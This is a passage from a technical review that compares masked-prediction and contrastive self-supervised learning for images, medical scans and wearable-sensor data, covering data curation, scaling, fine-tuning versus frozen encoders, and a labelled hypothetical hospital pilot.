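| Web images, uncurated | 142 million | 83.3 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 48.5 |
| Web images, curated | 142 million | 85.8 | 82.3 | 67.6 | 47.7 |

Training on 142 million images instead of 14 million lowered scores on ImageNet and iNaturalist when the larger set was uncurated, and raised them by at most about a point when it was curated. On segmentation, however, the uncurated images gave the best results. Selecting images by retrieval shifts the dataset towards pictures of nameable things, which suits classification. Oquab and colleagues found that the curated set helped more as the network grew, so the gain from more images could be larger with larger networks than they tried.

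Curation probably also explains much of DINOv2's lead over SEER. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) describes a later SEER network with 10 billion parameters, trained on a billion images. Oquab and colleagues list that network at 79.8% on an ImageNet linear probe. DINOv2 reached 86.5% with a ninth of the parameters and a seventh of the images, though its objective and type of network also differ.

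For *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues grouped 17 billion Instagram images into a hierarchy of clusters, then sampled 1.7 billion evenly across it so that common subjects didn't crowd out rare ones. They added public datasets and images retrieved as in DINOv2. In test runs of 200,000 updates, accuracy on iNaturalist 2021 was 70.1% with raw images, 81.3% with the balanced ones, 86.0% with the retrieved ones and 87.0% with the full mixture. Accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions, rose much less, from 70.3% to 72.8%. At 4,096 images per update, each run processes about 820 million samples, less than half a pass over the balanced set. Neither the raw nor the balanced images could have run out, so the gap between those two results must come from which images the network saw.

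### A mixed objective, and patches that get worse

The first stage of DINOv3's training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DINO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{iBOT}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KoLeo}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KoLeo}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\min_{j\neq i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

DINOv2 uses the same three terms. The DINO term is DINO's usual loss on whole crops, and the iBOT term adds latent prediction of hidden patches, with targets from the teacher. The KoLeo term pushes each image's vector $x_i$ away from its nearest neighbour among the $n$ images in a small batch, which resembles what negatives do but isn't InfoNCE.

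Each term in DINOv2's loss contributes something different. When Oquab and colleagues removed the masked term, the segmentation score on ADE20K fell from 47.1 to 44.2 and ImageNet accuracy fell by half a point. Removing KoLeo cut the score for retrieving photographs of the same building from 63.9 to 55.6 but barely changed segmentation. The success of these models at scale is therefore about as much evidence for masking as for contrastive learning, and it doesn't prove that contrastive learning scales.

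With longer training, ImageNet accuracy rose throughout Siméoni and colleagues' runs, but segmentation declined after about 200,000 updates, and with 7 billion parameters it ended below its early level. Web-DINO's falling ADE20K scores seem to show the same problem. Early in training, the features of a patch on a dog's ear resemble those of other patches on the dog, but later they also resemble those of unrelated patches, and all the patch features become more similar to the summary token. Siméoni and colleagues think the image-level loss gradually dominates the patch-level one.

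The decline began before the network could have finished one pass over the balanced set, so memorising those images can't be the main cause, and collecting more would not have prevented it.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a loss on the similarities between patches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}}=\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch features, scaled to length 1, and the rows of $X_G$ come from an earlier checkpoint whose patch features were still good. A 256-pixel crop has 256 patches, so each product is a table of 65,536 similarities between patches. The features can change as long as these similarities stay about the same. Siméoni and colleagues turned the loss on after a million updates, and segmentation improved within 10,000 more. Computing $X_G$ from larger images added another two points on ADE20K.

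*HERO* (2026), which describes a model for images of tissue, later applied the method for 20,000 updates, using a checkpoint from update 200,000 as the reference. The method may not help all models equally. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), anchoring to a DINO checkpoint made a ViT-B much better at matching points between images, but did not do so consistently for a ViT-L.

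A different objective might avoid the problem with less data and shorter training. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) introduces a method called JEM and compares it with DINOv2 at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, with both trained on the same images for 500,000 updates. JEM did better at every size. It also beat DINOv3 on several segmentation and depth tests, although DINOv3 had trained for twice as long on a dataset 12 times as large.

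### When a random subset beats the full dataset

Most of these comparisons change the kind of image as well as the number of images. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, avoided this by drawing random subsets from each of seven image collections. They trained a ViT-B with iBOT, the method that first combined the DINO loss with masked latent prediction. For each collection, they varied the number of distinct images but kept the total number of samples seen in training fixed. The scores are nearest-neighbour averages over tasks suited to each collection.

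| Collection | All images | Subset | Samples seen | Subset compared with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxar (satellite) | 51 million | 0.75 million | 200 million | +3.1 points |
| SATLAS (satellite) | 11 million | 0.7 million | 300 million | +1.1 points |
| Ego4D (first-person video) | 38 million | 2.4 million | 400 million | +1.1 points |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | about 0.64 million | 400 million | −4.6 points |

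On Maxar, training for 267 passes over 750,000 images gave better results than four passes over 51 million. The advantage appeared with three network sizes and also with DINOv2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though each run used a single random seed. It shrank to 0.8 points when the evaluation used a trained linear classifier instead of nearest neighbours. On YFCC15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs, any subset with at least a quarter of the images gave nearly the same result as the full set after training on 400 million samples, counting repeats.

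Satellite and video collections show the same places repeatedly, which would explain why most of their images are dispensable but not why the extra images do harm. A random subset has the same mix of subjects as the whole, so better selection doesn't obviously explain why a subset does better, and Barseghyan and colleagues leave the cause open. They used the same training settings for every subset size, and different settings might suit the full collection better.

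The ranking can also change with the length of training. Training on half of ImageNet scored 0.9 points higher than training on all of it after 20 million samples, but 4.7 points lower after 100 million. A short pilot run could therefore lead someone to discard images that would improve a longer run.

Barseghyan and colleagues tried to predict such results with a formula for accuracy,

$$\hat{y}=L-\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}-D\,[\log(1+U)]^{\beta}\,[\log(1+R)]^{\gamma}$$

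where $C$ is the number of samples seen, $U$ the number of unique images seen and $R$ the average number of times each appears. The other letters are constants fitted to each collection. Unlike the formulas they adapted from language modelling, this one allows a smaller dataset to win. Fitted to runs of up to 50 million samples, it predicted longer Maxar runs to within 0.9 points on average, against 1.2 for a formula that uses $C$ alone. On ImageNet it was off by 9.5 points, and the simpler formula by 5.1. Nobody can yet read off from short runs how many images a joint-embedding model needs.

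*LeJEPA* doesn't answer this question, because its scaling experiments enlarge the network and don't go beyond ImageNet. It does compare two I-JEPA models, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other pretrained for longer on ImageNet-22K. With frozen features and all labels, average accuracy over eight tests rose from 78.5% to 80.8% with the larger dataset. Accuracy on flowers rose from 86.5% to 98.5%, while accuracy on pets fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. ImageNet has many dog breeds and few flowers, so these differences again seem to come more from the change in subject matter than from the amount of data.

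In the same paper, LeJEPA networks pretrained on only 11,000 galaxy images classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and DINOv3 did. With one labeled image per class, however, the margin over a small DINOv3 was only about one percentage point (31.1% against 30.2%).

### Why CLIP is a separate case

CLIP is the usual example of a contrastive model that keeps improving with more data, but it learns from captions, a form of supervision that SimCLR lacks. A caption describes what somebody thought worth mentioning, so an image's colour histogram is rarely enough to identify the right caption. Captions can still allow other shortcuts, as Tonmoy found with audio.

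In Fan and colleagues' experiments, captions helped small networks most. CLIP led Web-DINO by 3.3 points at 1 billion parameters and trailed it by 0.9 at 7 billion. CLIP's flat curve might partly reflect tuning, since they used one recipe for every size. CLIP might also still have benefited from more data, since an existing MetaCLIP model that had processed 12.8 billion image-caption pairs scored 54.8, higher than any of the CLIP models they trained on 2 billion.

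Models may not need negatives to learn from captions. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) describes a model that learns from images and captions without negatives. With a ViT-Base trained on about 12 million pairs, it reached 32.2% on an ImageNet linear probe, compared with 31.9% for CLIP. When classifying images from the class names alone, it scored 13.5% and CLIP scored 12.4%. The experiment varied the network's size but not the number of pairs, so whether negatives start to matter with billions of captions remains untested.

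## Which objective should one choose for a given dataset?

The better objective depends on the views, the content of the images, the length of training and whether the encoder stays frozen, so the number of images is rarely enough to decide. Someone with a new dataset can check most of these factors before training and run a small pilot for the rest. Often, though, an existing pretrained model is already good enough.

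### Try existing models first

Testing an existing model takes much less time than pretraining a new one. In *Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Contrastive and Masked Autoencoder Methods*, Wolf, Payer and colleagues (2023) spent 10 to 14 days pretraining each of four models on a single graphics card, but only 2 to 30 minutes fine-tuning one.

A model pretrained on the same kind of image as the target dataset is not always the best choice. *Is Self-Supervised Pre-training on Satellite Imagery Better than ImageNet?* (2025) compared pretraining on satellite images with pretraining on ImageNet, using both SwAV and MAE, and found no consistent advantage for satellite images. A two-stage pretraining strategy did not change this. The study used ordinary colour images, so its findings may not apply to satellite data with extra spectral bands, which an ImageNet model can't take as input without changes.

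The better choice can also vary from task to task. *USat* (2023) compared an MAE pretrained on satellite images with one pretrained on ImageNet. The ImageNet model did better on EuroSAT (98.9% against 98.4%), and the satellite model did better on BigEarthNet (85.8 against 85.4). With gaps this small, pretraining a new model for either test would have been hard to justify.

For medical scans, one candidate is 3DINO (*A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging*, 2025), which its developers pretrained on 98,815 three-dimensional scans of several kinds. Another, for brain MRI, is BrainFound, which uses self-distillation. In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026) compared BrainFound's published results with those of their own masked models. At detecting Alzheimer's disease, BrainFound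 scored lower on one collection of scans (0.810 against 0.945) and higher on another (0.883 against 0.841). The comparison is rough because the two groups split and prepared the data differently, but it shows why one should test a model on one's own scans.

These scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

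### What to look at in the data

If no existing model does well enough, the following tendencies suggest which objective to try first, though they can conflict for the same dataset.

| | Try masked prediction first | Try a joint-embedding method first |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images | Up to about 100,000, if fine-tuning is possible | Several hundred thousand or more |
| Content | Scenes with many objects | One main subject per image |
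| Changes of view | Nobody knows which are harmless | Experts can name harmless ones |
| Irrelevant variation | Weak | Strong, and the views can alter it |
| Later task | Distances, positions, fine detail | Naming what an image shows |
| Encoder | Fine-tuned | Frozen |

For the first row, counting patients, places or recording sessions gives a better idea of how much data there is than counting files, which can greatly overstate a dataset's variety. Wolf and colleagues had 244,527 CT images, but these were slices from only 1,010 patients, or about 240 per patient. Neighbouring slices look nearly alike. For a masked model they are close to repeats, while a contrastive model may use them as negatives and learn to push them apart.

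Sampling common subjects less often and rare ones more often can also help. In *Xray-Visual Models*, this raised the ImageNet linear probe score of a network trained on social media images from 65.4% to 72.7%.

More pretraining scans of the right kind can still help a masked model. *Masked Image Modeling Advances 3D Medical Image Analysis* (2022) reports that a larger pretraining set raised the score for outlining organs in CT scans from 0.718 to 0.753 in one comparison and from 0.702 to 0.734 in another. Fine-tuning used at most 24 labelled scans, so pretraining had a lot to contribute. Both comparisons cover only masked prediction, so they don't show whether a contrastive model would have gained more.

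### Wearable sensors: when more hours stop helping

The most detailed evidence outside images comes from *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The team collected up to 40 million hours of data from watches worn by 165,090 people. Each item is a grid of 26 signals, such as heart rate and skin temperature, over 300 minutes. Their masked autoencoder hides 80% of the grid and predicts the missing values.

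The table shows results for a network with 110 million parameters. The error is for hidden values in new recordings, and the last two columns give accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Hours of data | Error on hidden values | Exercise or not | Which of 8 activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.67 | 68.3% | 51.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| 500,000 | 0.22 | 84.9% | 68.8% |
| 3.8 million | 0.19 | 87.5% | 64.2% |
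| 6.6 million | 0.19 | 90.3% | 68.5% |
| 40 million | 0.19 | – | – |

Going from 6.6 to 40 million hours of data did not reduce the error, but this may have reasons other than saturation. The extra 33 million hours came from 78,569 people who were already in the collection, which Narayanswamy and colleagues suggest upset the balance between people. They also suggest that filling in five-hour windows may be too easy a task. They tested the largest run only on predicting missing values. Between 3.8 and 6.6 million hours, the error had already stopped falling while accuracy at detecting exercise rose by 2.8 points, so a flat error doesn't prove that performance on later tasks has stopped improving.

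The smallest dataset, with 5,000 hours, has the opposite problem. Every run lasted 50,000 updates, which means about 205,000 passes over this dataset. A network with only 2 million parameters had an error of 0.50 on it, compared with 0.67 for the large network. With 6.6 million hours, the large network had the lower error. Someone with little sensor data should therefore try a small network before concluding that the objective is the problem.

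### Are there harmless changes of view?

Joint-embedding methods need changes of view that preserve an image's meaning. For satellite images, a change of scale is a good candidate because a town is still the same town at a different zoom. *SatDINO* (2025) argues that DINO suits these images because it already compares crops of different sizes. In its tests, models pretrained with DINO produced stronger features than MAE-based models.

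Safe views are harder to find for wearable sensors. Stretching a recording of someone running may make it look like walking, and cropping may remove some sensors altogether. Narayanswamy and colleagues settled on reversing the recording, stretching it and adding noise. They then compared MAE with SimCLR and DINO, using 6.6 million hours for each:

| Method | Exercise, frozen | Exercise, fine-tuned | Activity, frozen | Activity, fine-tuned |
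|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 84.7% | 90.3% | 49.4% | 68.5% |
| SimCLR | 66.5% | 74.9% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| DINO | 66.0% | 78.2% | 50.3% | 66.2% |

SimCLR's frozen features did no better than always answering "no exercise", which is correct for about 66.5% of the test recordings. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this, since all three methods had millions of hours of data. Unsuitable views are a more plausible explanation, although the experiment didn't vary them. The methods performed similarly at recognising activities.

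With well-chosen views, contrastive learning can work on very small datasets. *EventCLR* (Vaillant, Carlier et al., 2026) adapted SimCLR to event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. It creates views by shifting the recordings in space, cropping them in time and altering the strength of the brightness changes. With one labelled example per class, pretraining raised fine-tuned accuracy by 15.1 points on a gesture dataset with 1,077 training recordings. Sets of alterations that other researchers had designed for supervised training worked less well.

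### Strong noise and faint signals

Differences in contrast and sharpness between hospitals may be larger than the differences between healthy and diseased scans. Under Van Assel and colleagues' threshold, when irrelevant variation is strong, the augmented views need to imitate it, and more closely for reconstruction than for joint embedding. A linear probe trained to predict the hospital or scanner from the frozen features can test for this problem. If the probe is accurate and the disease is more common at some hospitals, a later classifier may rely on signs of the hospital instead of the disease.

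A pixel loss can also give too little weight to a useful signal because the signal is faint. Ergün and colleagues pretrained models with MAE and with I-JEPA-style latent prediction on 58,781 brain scans from 8,769 people. They also trained a version of MAE with an added loss on fine detail, which converts the real and reconstructed scans into spatial frequencies, discards the low ones and compares the rest. The table gives AUCs for four of their seven tests.

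| Test | MAE, frozen | MAE, fine-tuned | MAE with detail loss, fine-tuned | Latent prediction, frozen | Latent prediction, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (ADNI) | 0.914 | 0.866 | 0.945 | 0.680 | 0.759 |
| Alzheimer's (NACC) | 0.725 | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.672 | 0.663 |
| Tumour grade, low or high | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 0.590 | 0.655 |
| Autism | 0.616 | 0.580 | 0.597 | 0.531 | 0.569 |

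The detail loss helped most with Alzheimer's disease and tumours, where texture and sharp boundaries matter. It helped little with autism, whose effects on brain structure are subtle and spread out. Changing the loss to suit the disease made a difference of up to 0.08 in these cases.

MAE beat plain latent prediction on all seven tests, frozen and fine-tuned. The masks may explain much of this gap, because both methods hid 75% of each scan in scattered single patches, and Xie and Alanwar found that scattered masks greatly weaken latent prediction on photographs. The study also didn't test a contrastive method, so it supports MAE as a sensible first choice for brain scans but doesn't rule out the alternatives.

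### Labels and fine-tuning

Konstantakos and colleagues tested frozen encoders and found that DINO held up best with few labels. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders instead and found that masked prediction did best when labels were scarce.

Wolf and colleagues compared MoCo v2, BYOL and SwAV with SparK, which adapts the masked autoencoder to convolutional networks by skipping the hidden parts of the image. On detecting brain haemorrhages with 145 labelled training images, SparK reached an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.825 for MoCo v2 and 0.678 for the network without pretraining. With 425 images of lungs, BYOL led SparK by 0.854 to 0.828, but SparK led with half of the labels. On recognising organs, SparK and MoCo v2 tied at 0.981 with all 13,952 labelled images, and SparK led with fewer labels.

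From these results, Wolf and colleagues recommend SparK below about 150 labelled images per class, but they warn that this threshold depends heavily on the task. They varied the number of labelled images but kept the unlabelled set the same. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its score on these tasks, which may have inflated all the scores somewhat.

A comparison of objectives should always include each network without pretraining. Liu, Alavi and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series*, compared SimCLR and MAE on recognising six activities from a phone's motion sensor. With 1% of the labels, or about ten examples per activity, MAE scored 79.0% and SimCLR 65.1%. But the two methods used different networks, and without pretraining MAE's network scored 73.7% and SimCLR's 63.7%, so about 10 of the 14 points came from the network. Pretraining added 5.3 points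 for MAE and 1.4 for SimCLR.

On heart recordings, the networks differed even more. With 1% of the labels and no pretraining, SimCLR's network had an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 83%, and MAE's had 57%. Pretraining improved MAE by 10.7 points and SimCLR hardly at all. Liu and colleagues recommend SimCLR for heart data, but their figures support using its network more than they support using contrastive learning.

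Fine-tuning can do worse than freezing the encoder, even for masked models. Ergün and colleagues' MAE did better frozen than fine-tuned on three of their seven tests. In the ADNI test for Alzheimer's disease, one of five rounds of fine-tuning scored 0.616, while the frozen encoder scored 0.929 on the same patients. For the frozen tests, they trained a small attention layer that weights the patches, so MAE did not have to rely on a single summary token. Trying both options takes little compute compared with pretraining.

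### Using both objectives in sequence

Someone who wants both good frozen features and good fine-tuning results can start with masked prediction and then add a short contrastive stage. Training in sequence keeps the two losses from competing at each update, whereas ReCon trains with both at once and needs a stop-gradient between them.

*MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2024) refines trained masked models for a few epochs. A masked encoder's last blocks are often not its best, so the method attaches a separate contrastive loss to each of the later blocks (the last 12 in a ViT-H) instead of only the final one. In a test with another masked model, data2vec 2.0, this raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 80.7% to 82.3%.

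Their loss also replaces the usual partner with a different image:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(n_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\exp(n_i\cdot z_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(z_j\cdot z_i/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of an image, $n_i$ is the most similar vector in a queue of recent images, and the $z_j$ are the vectors of the other images in the batch. If the masked model already places two photographs of dogs close together, this loss pulls them closer. The loss works only because the first stage has produced reasonable neighbours.

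The table shows what refinement added to an MAE with a ViT-H, pretrained and refined on ImageNet:

| Test on ImageNet | MAE | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 label per class | 7.2% | 59.5% |
| 5 labels per class | 40.2% | 73.8% |
| 1% of labels | 72.8% | 77.4% |
| 10% of labels | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| Linear probe, all labels | 78.2% | 83.7% |

The gain from contrastive refinement is very large with one label per class and less than one point with 10% of the labels. When Alkin and colleagues fine-tuned other masked models on all the labels, refinement added at most 0.2 points on ImageNet. Refinement seems mainly to sort features into classes, which training with many labels can also achieve.

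Training a network to match each image with its nearest neighbour may suit data with few safe augmentations. When Alkin and colleagues removed colour changes and blur from the refinement of a data2vec 2.0 model, its nearest-neighbour accuracy fell by half a percentage point, but its accuracy with one label per class rose from 61.7% to 63.4%. However, they used all 1.28 million ImageNet images for both pre-training and refinement. In a small medical collection, the nearest neighbour might be another scan of the same patient, which would teach the network to recognise patients.

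In the pipeline from *Xray-Visual Models*, a ViT-H scored 87.1% on ImageNet and 75.1% on Kinetics-700 after the MAE and hashtag stages. The contrastive stage with captions raised these to 87.3% and 75.2%, and adding SimCLR's loss to that stage brought another 0.2 and 0.6 points. The main benefit of the contrastive stage is that the model can then match images with text, for example to classify images by class name. The comparison starts after the MAE stage, so it doesn't measure what MAE contributed. Hospitals usually have no equivalent of billions of hashtags, so Alkin and colleagues' two-stage recipe is more practical for them to copy.

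### A hypothetical pilot with 60,000 scans

*This example is invented, including the scores.* A hospital has 60,000 unlabelled chest scans, one per patient, and 3,000 labelled scans from other patients, half of whom have a certain lung disease. The team uses 1,000 labelled scans to train classifiers, 1,000 to choose settings and checkpoints, and 1,000 for a final test.

The team compares MAE with MoCo v3 on 6,000, 18,000 and 60,000 scans, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. At 200 scans per update, 200 epochs take 6,000, 18,000 and 60,000 updates respectively. The team then repeats the two smaller runs with 60,000 updates each. The run on all 60,000 scans is the same under both schedules, so there are five runs per objective.

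The team saves ten checkpoints from each run and gives both objectives the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate. It tests every checkpoint in the same two ways, with a small attention-based classifier on the frozen encoder and with fine-tuning. Without pretraining, the network has an AUC of 0.60 frozen and 0.74 fine-tuned. The table gives the test AUC of the checkpoint that did best on the validation scans:

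| Scans | Epochs | Updates | MAE, frozen | MAE, fine-tuned | MoCo v3, frozen | MoCo v3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 200 | 6,000 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 18,000 | 200 | 18,000 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 18,000 | 667 | 60,000 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 60,000 | 200 | 60,000 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

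Fine-tuned MoCo v3 scores 0.79 with 6,000 scans when it is trained for longer. With equal epochs, its training is too short and it scores slightly below the network without pretraining, so the team might wrongly conclude that contrastive learning fails on 6,000 scans. Using ten times as many scans raises MoCo v3's score by 0.05 when the number of updates is equal. The gain is 0.11 when the number of epochs is equal, because the larger dataset then also gets more updates.

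If the hospital has to keep the encoder frozen, these scores favor MoCo v3, which leads by 0.07 on the full set. If it can fine-tune, the difference of 0.01 could easily be chance, because an AUC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.013 with 1,000 test patients, half of them ill. The team could then decide by cost or by a second task. A hospital that can fine-tune but has only 6,000 scans would have reason to prefer MAE, which scores 0.83 against 0.79 for MoCo v3, though it should repeat both runs with new random seeds first.

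More scans would probably help MoCo v3, whose frozen score rises by 0.04 each time the dataset roughly triples. MAE's fine-tuned score is flat from 18,000 scans on, but a larger network or longer training might change that. If MoCo v3's frozen score had stayed at 0.73 for all three dataset sizes, the team should have changed the views before collecting more scans.

The checkpoints can also reveal overfitting. Suppose MAE's fine-tuned score on 6,000 scans peaks at 0.83 after 30,000 updates and falls to 0.80 by the end, while its error on new scans rises. The encoder is then probably memorising, and the team should stop earlier or use a smaller network. If the team had saved only the final checkpoint, it would have underestimated MAE's best score by 0.03 and overestimated the benefit of extra scans.

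One more run could add a short contrastive stage to the MAE trained on all 60,000 scans. If the resulting encoder scored 0.82 frozen and 0.84 fine-tuned, the hospital could use it for both purposes. If the frozen score stayed near 0.74, the team should check whether each scan's nearest neighbours show the same disease or only come from the same scanner.
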